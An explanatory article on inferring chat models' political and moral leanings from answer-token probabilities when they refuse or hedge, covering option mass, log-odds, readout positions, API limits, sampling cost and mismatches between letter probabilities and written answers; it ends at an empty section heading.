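# Reading a Chat Model's Lean from Answer-Token Probabilities When It Refuses or Hedges

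## What are answer-token probabilities, and why look at them when a model declines to answer?

Answer-token probabilities are the probabilities a language model assigns to short answers such as "A", "yes" or "disagree" as the next piece of text. Researchers use them to study the political and moral positions of chat models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models often decline to take a side on a contested question, or only describe both sides. Even then, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and one is nearly always more probable than its rival. Some researchers treat the more probable answer as the model's lean.

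Suppose a user asks a chat model whether the government should raise the retirement age to 67, and it replies, "Raising the retirement age would ease the pressure on pension budgets, but it weighs more heavily on people in physical jobs. The right choice depends on which of these matters more to you." This reply takes no position. But before writing the first word, the model scored every word it could have started with. The table shows an example of these scores, using invented figures.

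| Possible first token | Logit (raw score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Raising | 8.00 | 46% |
| There | 7.22 | 21% |
| I | 6.81 | 14% |
| The | 6.37 | 9% |
| No | 5.68 | 4.5% |
| Yes | 4.58 | 1.5% |
| All others together | | 4% |

"No" is three times as probable as "Yes". Someone who looked only at those two rows could report that the model opposes a higher retirement age, although its written reply doesn't oppose one. Researchers disagree about whether that report would be fair.

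### How a chat model produces a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. In the example, p(No) / p(Yes) = exp(5.68 − 4.58) = exp(1.10), or about 3. Increasing the logit of the token "Raising" would shrink both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio would not change. This property is much of the argument for reading a lean from very small probabilities.

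The software then picks one token. In ordinary sampling, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "No" would open about one reply in 22. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so "No" would never open a reply.

The chosen token joins the text, the model computes a fresh set of logits for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response t_1, t_2, …, t_n to a question q is therefore a product:

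P(response) = p(t_1 | q) × p(t_2 | q, t_1) × … × p(t_n | q, t_1, …, t_(n−1))

The model computes the probabilities for each token from all the tokens before it. Once the reply has opened with "Raising", the 4.5% probability of "No" no longer affects what follows. The usual way to extract an answer, the first-token readout, picks the listed option with the highest probability at the first position. It uses one probability distribution and ignores the dozens or hundreds of others that produced the rest of the reply.

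Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model, which only continues text and may follow a question with another question. They then train it further to follow instructions and converse, which turns it into a chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model. The difference shows up in the probabilities. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, asked both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether they agreed with a statement about state security measures, and told them to respond with "yes" or "no". The base version's prediction was neither word. Further training makes a model more likely to follow such an instruction. Developers can also use it to teach the model to decline political questions or balance its answers.

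### Refusals, hedges and forced choices

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines three ways a reply can withhold a position: refusal, avoidance and what it terms reasonable pluralism. The definitions use M(x) for the output of model M on input x. In a refusal, M(x) = ∅, meaning that the output has no content on the question. In avoidance, the model gives related material that does not answer the question, so the distance in meaning between M(x) and a direct answer y* exceeds some threshold k. In the paper's example, a model asked what share of the budget should go to schools states the ages of the pupils. In reasonable pluralism, M(x) = {y_1, …, y_m}, the set of all reasonable viewpoints.

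For probability readings, a hedge is a response that discusses the question and balances the sides without committing to one. It resembles reasonable pluralism but doesn't have to cover as much. The retirement-age reply above counts as a hedge even though it mentions only one consideration on each side. Avoidance is harder to classify, and researchers who sort replies into "refusal" and "neutral" can reasonably put it under either.

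Fisher and colleagues propose a decision procedure in which a model gives a pluralistic answer whenever someone asks for an opinion on a debated matter and a fair overview is feasible. In their test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave such an answer to 99.3% of political opinion prompts. A balanced reply may therefore be what the developer trained the model to write, so it is not in itself evidence of an unstated lean.

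When a chat model refuses or hedges, researchers who still want a position can use a forced choice, a format that allows only listed answers and so prevents a balanced discussion. They look for a lean, which is a preference for one side of an issue that persists when the question is asked in equivalent forms. One forced answer, or one pair of probabilities, can't show that a preference persists.

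### Where the practice came from

The method comes from multiple-choice knowledge tests. A researcher gives the model a question with options A to D and takes the letter with the highest probability as its answer, which avoids having to interpret free text. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues applied the same scoring to public-opinion polls in a question set named OpinionQA, where no option is correct and the probabilities are taken to represent an opinion. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used lists of words instead of letters. They took the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis, and followed each with a sentence that had a blank between "I" and "with this statement". Among the ten most probable fillers, they added up the probabilities of words such as "agree",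 "support" and "endorse", did the same for words such as "disagree", "refute" and "oppose", and recorded strong agreement when the first total exceeded the second by more than 0.3. They did this only for encoder-only models such as BERT, which fill gaps rather than write replies and so cannot refuse. For models that generate text, they classified the text itself and discarded responses on which their classifier had low confidence.

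Researchers also use answer-token probabilities from models that can refuse. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) gave models parliamentary motions with a prompt that allowed only "for" or "against" as answers. For the Llama models, it applied softmax to the logits of those two words and treated the result as the model's certainty. For GPT models, it got the same figures from the log probabilities that OpenAI's API returns. The calculation leaves out every other word the model might have used, including the opening of a refusal.

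### How often current models decline or balance

Refusal rates for 2026 models run from below 1% to 100%, and most of that spread comes from what the researchers asked for.

The low figures come from requests for help with a task. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models paired requests for help with opposing sides of a political dispute. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%. The share of replies with unrequested caveats or counterarguments was much higher, ranging from 27% for DeepSeek to 42% for Claude. This category is broader than hedging, since a reply can argue the requested case in full and add a sentence for the other side.

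Such behaviour also depends on the text placed before a conversation, as well as on the model's training. Anthropic starts every conversation on its Claude website with a text about even-handedness. When Phan and colleagues added that text to a separate set of prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, without changing the model's weights, its score for direct, substantive help fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, while its score for treating the two sides in the same tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%.

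Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models for essays, speeches, press releases and similar texts in Swedish on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. Of the 146,350 outputs, 0.9% were refusals, ranging from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek. When the prompt did not call the proposal a good or a bad idea, at least half the texts from OpenAI's model were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals. The same was true on 43 proposals for Gemini, 31 for Claude, 22 for Mistral, 11 for DeepSeek and 9 for Grok. Another language model labelled the texts, and the planned check by human coders is still incomplete. The results may also understate how neutral the models are, because the paper's example of a neutral prompt requests an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a case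 in favour. When told to argue that a proposal was a bad idea, every model did so at least 97% of the time on average.

Refusal rates are different for questions about the model's own view or about a single divisive issue. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that GPT refused 7% of the time on abortion, while the other five systems in the audit refused 76% to 100% of the time. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservative users significantly more often. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) attached a biography of the user to prompts on political topics, and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time at the first attempt, compared with 2.4% for GPT-6 Luna. Refusal rates can also depend on the language of the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that, on Swiss referendum proposals, Gemini refused most often in German and Grok in French.

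*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, describes the test closest in format to a probability reading. Researchers gave seven chatbots of 2025 the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked for the model's preferences, told it to pick one of the listed answers, and repeated that instruction up to five times after a refusal. Most chatbots answered after one or two reminders. Gemini kept refusing, saying that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 had regularly answered, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused much more often. When Sonnet 4.5 did choose, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the user insisted. Brookings gives no refusal percentages, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

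All of these results are based on written replies. Researchers can read the full set of logits only in open models such as Llama. For commercial systems, they see only what the provider's interface returns, so much of the evidence about refusal concerns systems whose probabilities outsiders cannot fully inspect.

### A suppressed preference, or a product of the format

The three-to-one odds for "No" in the retirement example can be understood in two ways. The first is that training taught the model to open with "Raising", "There" or "I" without changing its preference between the two answers. This is possible because, under softmax, increasing only the logits of the balanced openings would make "Yes" and "No" both rare while keeping the odds between them the same.

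Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found a similar pattern in the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B by comparing them before and after alignment training, the further training meant to make a model safe and useful. The partisan direction in the base model was still present afterwards, but the training had compressed the variation along it, and the output became consistently balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts the causal path from it to the generated text.

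Tam's evidence for a hidden partisan direction supports the probability reading less than it seems to, because it comes from the network's internal representations, which a first-token readout doesn't measure. Answer-token probabilities are part of the network's output. If training cut the path from those representations to the output, the odds between "Yes" and "No" may reflect little of the structure that remains inside.

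On the other account, the odds show only how the model would have answered in a format it seldom uses unprompted. In the example, 94% of the probability lies on tokens other than "Yes" and "No", and even "No" might have begun "No single retirement age suits every worker". Telling the model to answer with one word removes that ambiguity, but the figure then describes a different situation, in which the model has to pick. Sonnet 4.5's remark that its choice was arbitrary fits this account, but it is weak evidence. A model's explanation of its own answer is more generated text, and Brookings kept only the most frequent of three answers, which its researchers admit can hide inconsistency.

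A researcher can help distinguish the two accounts by asking instead whether to keep the retirement age where it is. The odds should then favour "Yes" if they reflect a preference against a higher age, but "No" may well stay ahead if they reflect the format.

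## How is a lean calculated from the probabilities?

A researcher calculates a lean by giving the model a contested question with a fixed set of answers, reading the probabilities of the matching answer tokens at one position in the response, and comparing them. Studies carry out these steps differently, which can change the size of the lean or even its direction.

Suppose a researcher presents the statement "The government should raise the retirement age to 67", lists the options "A. Agree" and "B. Disagree", and asks the model to choose one. The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of the response.

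| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| I | 0.900 |
| As | 0.060 |
| A | 0.012 |
| B | 0.004 |
| All others together | 0.024 |

"I" and "As" would typically open replies such as "I don't take sides on this" and "As an AI model, I have no opinion".

### Option mass, option share and log-odds

The researcher first decides which tokens count as each answer. A model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of a short word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Each version has its own probability, so a researcher who misses a common one will understate the probability of that answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models' probabilities match the odds described in a text, such as the chance of drawing a red marble from a bag. For the answer "red", it adds up the probabilities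 of "red", "Red" and the same two forms with a space in front.

Some tokens are also ambiguous. "A" may be the option letter or the first word of a sentence such as "A higher retirement age would ease the pressure on pensions". "B" has no such everyday use, so if "A" stands for "agree", agreement can look more probable than it is. Using whole words as the options avoids this problem, but a tokenizer may split "disagree" or "unacceptable" into pieces, and the first piece may also begin other words.

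With the variants added up, P(A) and P(B) give three figures:

Option mass = P(A) + P(B) = 0.012 + 0.004 = 0.016, or 1.6%

Option share of A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.012 / 0.016 = 75%

Log-odds = ln(P(A) / P(B)) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Positive log-odds here indicate a lean towards agreement, negative log-odds indicate a lean towards disagreement, and zero indicates no preference. With two options, the share and the log-odds contain the same information, because the share equals 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

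The option share and the log-odds both leave out the option mass. A model that put 0.72 on A and 0.24 on B would have the same 75% share and 1.10 log-odds as the model in the table, so a chart of option shares would put both at the same point. But its option mass would be 96%, so it would open nearly every reply with a letter, while the model in the table would do so about once in 63 replies.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) checked for this problem in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, and added up the probability on the listed answers, excluding refusal. The total was at least 30% on average, and notably higher for models further trained on human feedback. They describe the check as necessary to ensure that the normalised figures are more than noise.

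Lovering and colleagues consider it unclear what a share means when the option mass is around 30%, and they start to interpret shares above about 75%. They accept that a meaningful preference could exist at lower values but set that case aside. The 1.6% in the example is far below both figures. But neither figure is a tested cut-off for political questions. The 30% is an average that Santurkar and colleagues observed, and Lovering and colleagues chose their levels for questions about marbles, trees and random numbers.

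Further training tends to raise the option mass on such neutral questions. On the marble questions, Llama 3.1 8B's option mass rose from 38% in the base model to 80% in the chat model. On a contested question, training can lower the option mass if it teaches the model to open with a caveat.

A 75% share means three out of four letter-first replies would open with "A". It doesn't show how strong the preference is. Lovering and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text about a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model put a 99.7% probability on red, although the correct chance was just over 50%. A slight difference between two answers can therefore produce a share close to 100%.

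With three or more options, researchers have to decide what to compare. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) examines how a history of good or bad deeds in the prompt affects a model's next choice among a morally positive, a neutral and a negative action. It applies softmax to the logits of the three option labels, and rotates the labels across the actions. Its log-odds compare the positive action with the other two combined:

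Log-odds(positive) = ln[p(positive) / (p(neutral) + p(negative))]

Under this definition, a model that gives each of the three actions a third of the probability scores ln(1/2), or about −0.69, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the model favours the negative action. A researcher can compare only the positive and negative actions by leaving the neutral one out of the ratio.

### Why some studies use a log scale

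Log-odds make changes visible when the probabilities are tiny. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three small open models whether actions were acceptable, sometimes referring to a rule and sometimes to the consequences. Shi scored words rather than option letters, adding up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", and separately those of "Unacceptable", "unacceptable", "No" and "no". Subtracting the logarithm of the second total from the logarithm of the first gives the log-odds of acceptance, which Shi calls a logit difference.

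In 59% of the benchmark examples, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 10%. Shi then changed the models' internal activations and measured the effect on their judgments. In one group of 60 examples with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the logit difference rose by 2.025 on average, which multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 7.6. If the total probability of acceptance started at 0.1%, that shift would raise it only to about 0.8%, a change that a reader could easily overlook on a probability scale.

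Like any log-odds, Shi's measure leaves out the option mass (the total probability on the answer options), so a low mass is easy to miss unless the researcher also reports it.

### The refusal option

Many surveys list refusal as an answer. In the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues used, a question might have four substantive answers, A to D, followed by "E. Refused". They calculated two separate figures:

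Option share of A = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

Refusal probability = p(E) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D) + p(E)]

The first formula leaves out refusal before normalising, so the shares describe only the substantive answers. In the retirement example, suppose the researcher adds "C. Prefer not to answer" and the model gives it a probability of 0.016, with "A" and "B" unchanged. The refusal probability is then 0.016 / 0.032, or 50%, and the share for agreement is still 75%. If the researcher kept refusal in the denominator, agreement would fall to 37.5% and disagreement to 12.5%, but their log-odds would still be 1.10.

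The 50% refusal probability in this example covers only the listed option "C", so it misses most of the refusals. Neither formula includes the 96% on "I" and "As", even though those tokens probably begin the model's ordinary refusals. The rule of Santurkar and colleagues thus separates the survey answer "Refused" from the other survey answers, but doesn't measure how often a chat model would decline in its own words. Most of the models they tested in 2023 date from before ChatGPT, so the difference mattered less for those models than it does for current chat models.

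Surveys also list hedges such as "Neither" or "About the same". When Santurkar and colleagues compared models with human respondents, they assigned whole numbers to the ordered answers and gave a final hedging option the average of those numbers. If "Very good" is 1 and "Very bad" is 2, "Neither good nor bad" is 1.5. A listed hedge therefore pulls the result towards the middle, unlike a listed refusal, which doesn't affect it.

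### Where in the response to read

Researchers read the answer-token probabilities in four main settings. In the table, q is the question and r is a reasoning text the model generated.

| Setting | Probability of "A" | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| First position | p(A given q) | The question alone |
| After a fixed answer prefix | p(A given q and "Answer:") | The question and a text that already announces an answer |
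| Restricted vocabulary | p(A given q, and only "A" or "B" allowed) | The question and the exclusion of all other tokens |
| After reasoning | p(A given q and r) | The question and one particular reasoning text |

The probabilities at the first position come closest to what a user would see, because the model is free to open with a refusal. This freedom can also make the option mass very low there.

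A fixed prefix such as "Answer:" usually raises the option mass, because a letter is a natural continuation and "As an AI model" is not. But the researcher wrote the prefix, and the model might almost never have written it. If the prefix raised the option mass in the retirement example to 95%, the new share would describe the model's choice once the prefix had committed it to answering. That share could be 75%, but it could also be 60% or 40%, since the model computes new logits for the longer text.

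Even the space after the colon can affect the reading. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" and "D" with a leading space are different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on multiple-choice knowledge tests with 15 open models. In one version, the prompt ended with a space and the researchers read the bare letter, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. In the other, the prompt ended with the colon and they read the letter together with its space. The second version raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 61.5% to 63.9%. It also put Qwen 2.5 72B in first place on MMLU, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had led in the first version. The largest difference, about 11%, was on another test.

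Accuracy shows which version works better on a knowledge test, but a contested question has no correct answer, so a researcher who gets different shares from the two versions can't use accuracy to tell which is right. Reporting both shares would at least show whether the direction of the lean depends on a space.

Restricting the vocabulary sounds like a stronger intervention, but at a single position it gives exactly the option share. The software sets the logit of every token except "A" and "B" to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. Softmax over the two remaining logits then gives

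exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)] = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

For the retirement example, this is 75% again. The restricted output puts 100% of the probability on the two letters, so it no longer shows that they started with only 1.6%. Unlike this restriction, an instruction to answer with one letter changes the logits themselves, because it changes the text that the model reads.

The study of parliamentary motions, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used this two-token calculation on "for" and "against" for its Llama models. It covers 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. With P₊ for the probability of "for" and P₋ for the probability of "against", its measure of certainty is

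certainty = max(P₊, P₋) / (P₊ + P₋)

This value ranges from 0.5, when the two words are equally likely, to 1, when one word has all of their combined probability. It does not include the direction of the vote, which the study takes from the model's answer.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, certainty was close to 1 on most motions, while Llama 2 7B's values were much more spread out. The study interprets the GPT results as strong and stable ideological commitments. The marble example is a reason to interpret them more cautiously, because GPT-4o was almost certain there about a nearly even choice. Further training can push a model's probabilities closer to 0 or 1 without giving it a stronger view.

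Refusal is a smaller problem in this study than in the retirement example. The two GPT models gave no invalid outputs in any of the three countries, and most other models gave almost none. Mistral 7B was the exception, with 14.9% invalid outputs on the Dutch motions, although the study states elsewhere that the models consistently produced only the two words. But valid outputs don't reveal the option mass, because the researchers set the temperature to zero. A model that gave "for" a probability of only 40% could still answer "for" every time, as long as no other token had a higher probability.

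Reading after reasoning raises a different difficulty. A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text before its answer, and by the end that text may already contain the decision. If it closes with "so I would choose A", the probability of "A" will be close to 100%, and it mostly shows that the model copied its own conclusion. Another run may end with "B" at close to 100%. To get the model's overall tendency, the researcher has to average over many reasoning texts:

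P(final answer is A) = Σ_r p(r given q) × p(A given q and r)

If three in four reasoning texts led to "A", the average probability of "A" would be about 75%, though each reading would be close to 0% or 100%. Some runs may also end in a refusal, with no position where an answer letter would fit.

*Mind the Gap* has some evidence on this from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was prompted to reason step by step. On MMLU, reasoning raised accuracy from 63.9% to 70.1%, and the treatment of the space no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. But the letters' probabilities became a less reliable guide to how often the answers were correct, as the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.5 to 3.75 percentage points. This may not hold for opinions or for current reasoning models.

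### Scoring sentences and sampling replies

A researcher can score complete answers instead of answer letters, for example by comparing the probability of "I agree with this statement" with that of "I disagree with this statement". This includes the many replies that open with "I", which are ignored when only the letters are scored.

The lean calculated from sentences can be the opposite of the lean calculated from letters. In the retirement example, suppose that after "I" the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.002 and "disagree" 0.004, and that the rest of each sentence is equally probable. The openings "I agree" and "I disagree" then have probabilities of 0.90 × 0.002 = 0.0018 and 0.90 × 0.004 = 0.0036. Replies that open with these words therefore favour disagreement by two to one, although replies that open with a letter favour agreement by three to one.

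A long sentence also tends to have a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. To adjust for length, researchers can divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, but the resulting per-token average favours familiar phrases.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, define a measure that covers every way of giving an answer. They put moral scenarios with two possible actions to 28 models. The action likelihood is the total probability of all token sequences that express a preference for an action:

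p(action a given x) = Σ p(s given x), over every sequence s that means a

Here x is the scenario. "A", "I would choose A" and a sentence describing the action all count toward the action's total. No one can list all such sequences, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the total by sampling. They generated replies at temperature 1, sorted them by action with a set of rules, and counted them. They used 10 replies per question form for the 680 ambiguous scenarios and 5 for the 687 clear ones.

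Each scenario came in six question forms, made from three templates with the two actions in either order. The marginal action likelihood is the probability of an action averaged over the six forms. A model can average 50% by choosing at random in every form, or by always choosing action 1 in three forms and action 2 in the other three. To distinguish these cases, Scherrer and colleagues also measured how uncertain the model was within each form and how much its answers differed between forms. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but seven, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, averaged a split of about 80 to 20 between the two actions.

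Refusals had little chance to affect these figures. When models refused, the researchers told them not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions, which was usually enough to get a valid answer. They dropped any remaining invalid answers from the count. If a form produced no valid answers, they set its likelihood to 0.5.

The 0.5 rule makes a model that always refuses look evenly divided. It also weakens the measured lean of a model that sometimes refuses. If a model always chose action 1 in three forms and always refused in the other three, its score would be (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 for action 2 would come entirely from refusals. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) keeps this rule and takes 60 samples per scenario, although its sorting procedure has a separate category for refusals. Reporting the refusal rate next to the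 likelihood would let readers tell a refusal from an even split.

### Access to the probabilities

What researchers can read from a commercial model depends on the provider's interface, or API, and has varied between models.

In 2023, OpenAI's interface gave Santurkar and colleagues the 100 most probable tokens, and AI21's gave them 10. Scherrer and colleagues reported that year that the interfaces for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 gave no direct access to token probabilities, which was one reason they used sampling. The study of parliamentary motions got log probabilities from OpenAI for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to grade replies for political even-handedness. It used next-token probabilities for Claude's grades, but these were not available for GPT-5, so it used GPT-5's written output instead and could not fully match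 the two graders' confidence thresholds.

An interface can also return unusable log probabilities. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used models to label the moral values in texts with 0 or 1. DeepSeek's official interface returned a log probability of −9999.0 for every candidate token of DeepSeek-V3, whatever settings the researchers chose. This converts to a probability of zero for every token, so the share for each answer cannot be calculated. Because DeepSeek has published the model's weights, a researcher with enough computing power could avoid this limit of the interface by calculating the logits directly.

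The share can't be calculated exactly when one of the answers is missing from a short list of tokens. Suppose an interface returned only the three most probable tokens in the retirement example, "I", "As" and "A". They add up to 0.972, which leaves 0.028 for all other tokens. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing answer the highest probability it could have, which is the smaller of the leftover probability and the lowest probability on the list. For "B", that is 0.012, so the share for agreement would be 50%. Chen and colleagues, who requested the 20 most probable tokens, treated a missing opposite label as zero, which would make the share 100%. The true share is 75%. A researcher can report the whole range from 50% to 100%, which shows that agreement is at least as probable as disagreement but not how much more probable it is.

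### The cost of sampling instead

A researcher who can't see the probabilities can instead generate many replies at temperature 1 and count how many open with each option letter. Each reply needs to be only one token long, so a single sample takes little compute. But when the option mass is low, most samples contain no information about the share.

At an option mass of 1.6%, 1,000 samples give about 16 letter-first answers. If the true share for agreement is 75%, the standard error of the estimate is

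√(0.75 × 0.25 / 16) ≈ 0.108, or about 11 percentage points

A rough 95% interval would run from 54% to 96%. In general, the standard error is about √(s(1 − s) / (N × m)), where N is the number of samples, m is the option mass and s is the true share. To reduce it to 2 percentage points, the researcher would need about 469 letter-first answers, and therefore about 29,300 samples. A survey of 100 such questions would need nearly 3 million samples.

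The sample sizes in the moral studies are far too small to estimate the odds between two rare letters. Sixty samples would produce about one letter-first answer on average, with a 38% chance of none. The two studies avoid much of the problem because they also count answers in words, and Scherrer and colleagues told reluctant models not to refuse. Both steps produce more usable answers, but the result then describes what the model writes, or what it writes under pressure to choose, rather than the odds between the letters.

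## How often do the probabilities and the written answer disagree, and why?

On opinion questions, the most probable option letter differed from the written answer 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% of the time for the largest. These models date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement for current ones. The disagreement arises mainly because a chat model can begin an answer or a refusal in many ways, while the option-letter probabilities cover only replies that begin with an option letter.

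### The measurement on opinion questions

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA to six chat models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a larger model from the same developer. They asked each question ten times, shuffling the options each time, and averaged the mismatch rate across runs. The models wrote their replies at temperature zero.

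In every prompt, the researchers told the model to select one of the listed options, but they varied how strictly they specified the form of the reply.

| Instruction level | What the prompt added |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing |
| Medium | Give only a single letter |
| High | Start the answer with a single letter |
| Example | A sample question with placeholder options, ending in "Answer: C" |

Santurkar and colleagues left the option "Refused" out of the first-token readout, but Wang and colleagues kept it. They therefore counted a written refusal as a match if the letter for "Refused" was the most probable.

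The design produces nearly 100,000 replies, too many to sort by hand. A simple search for an option letter followed by a full stop correctly identified the answer in only 55% of test replies, so the researchers labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a copy of Mistral 7B on four fifths of them. The trained copy matched the human label on 99% of the rest, so sorting errors can explain very little of a mismatch rate in the tens of percent.

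The refusal figures include at least some hedges. When asked whether men or women in high political office are better role models for children, one model set out what some people might argue on each side, and the annotators labelled its reply "Refused".

In the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate fell with size, from 66.2% for the 7B model to 13.3% for the 70B model. For comparison, two independent random choices from five options would disagree 80% of the time. The Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama models. Moving from the low to the high instruction reduced the mismatch in every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, but didn't eliminate it.

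Refusals caused much of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time, while Llama 2 70B refused less than 10%. But a 51.4% refusal rate can't explain all of a 66.2% mismatch rate, and Wang and colleagues report that a considerable part of the mismatch didn't involve refusal. In those cases, the model gave a written answer that differed from the one its letter probabilities favoured.

With the example template, which included the sample "Answer: C", the first-token readout for Llama 2 70B was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the high instruction. The options were in random order, so "C" did not correspond to any particular opinion. The written answers were spread much more evenly over the letters. When the researchers changed the sample to "Answer: A/B/C", both the readout and the written answers moved towards "A" and "B". Researchers usually add an example to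 make replies easier to read automatically, but in five of the six models the example template produced more mismatches than the high instruction.

### The same comparison on knowledge tests

On a knowledge test, a researcher can check which of two conflicting answers is correct. Wang and colleagues ran the comparison on MMLU with the medium instruction. The last row gives figures for Google's Gemma 7B from *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team.

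| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy of first-token readout | Accuracy of written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

The written answer was more accurate than the first-token readout for every model in the table, and for Gemma the gap was more than 20 percentage points. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A researcher who used only the first-token readout would have concluded that Gemma scored little better than that.

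Comparing accuracy also misses most of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B's two accuracy figures are only 6.1 points apart, although the two methods gave different answers to more than half the questions. The methods could have chosen different wrong answers, or each could have been right on questions the other got wrong, without changing the accuracy gap by much. Similarly, two methods could put a model at the same average position on a political scale and still disagree on most of the questions.

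*Look at the Text* also tested how steady each kind of answer was when the question changed in ways that should not matter. The researchers added typos, swapped letters or words, or reordered the options, and calculated the entropy of the resulting answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the fraction of runs that gave answer a. The entropy is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the runs split evenly between two answers. When the researchers swapped words, Gemma's entropy was 0.53 for the first-token readout and 0.32 for the written answer. For Mistral 7B, whose two readings rarely differed, the figures were 0.25 and 0.27. Reordering the options caused the most instability, partly because models tend to pick particular letters and positions. With reordered options, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.04 for the readout and 0.68 for the written answer.

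Written answers to the opinion questions were also steadier in five of the six models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refuses all ten times has an entropy of zero and so counts as perfectly steady. Llama 2 7B refused about half the time, so some of its apparent consistency probably comes from repeated refusals.

The mismatch rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Beyond Probabilities*, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) ended the prompt with "The correct answer is" before reading the letter probabilities, and compared the most probable letter with a freely written reply. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two disagreed on 18.6% of MMLU questions, compared with 51.4% in the table. The added words probably helped, since such a prefix usually raises the option mass. But for Mistral 7B Instruct, the two disagreed on 60.8% of questions, while Wang and colleagues found few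 mismatches for either version of that model. The prefix evidently doesn't help every model, though the two studies may also differ in other ways that affect the comparison.

Agreement also varied by test. For Llama 2 70B Chat, it was 93.4% on Belebele (where a passage contains the answer), 84.5% on MMLU, and 78.1% on TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions). None of these tests includes opinion questions, but the differences are a reason not to assume that a rate from a knowledge test holds for political questions.

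Lyu and colleagues also tried scoring the full text of each option instead of its letter, but this reduced agreement with the written reply in most cases. For Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA, agreement was 26.4% with full text and 82.9% with letters.

### Evidence from newer models

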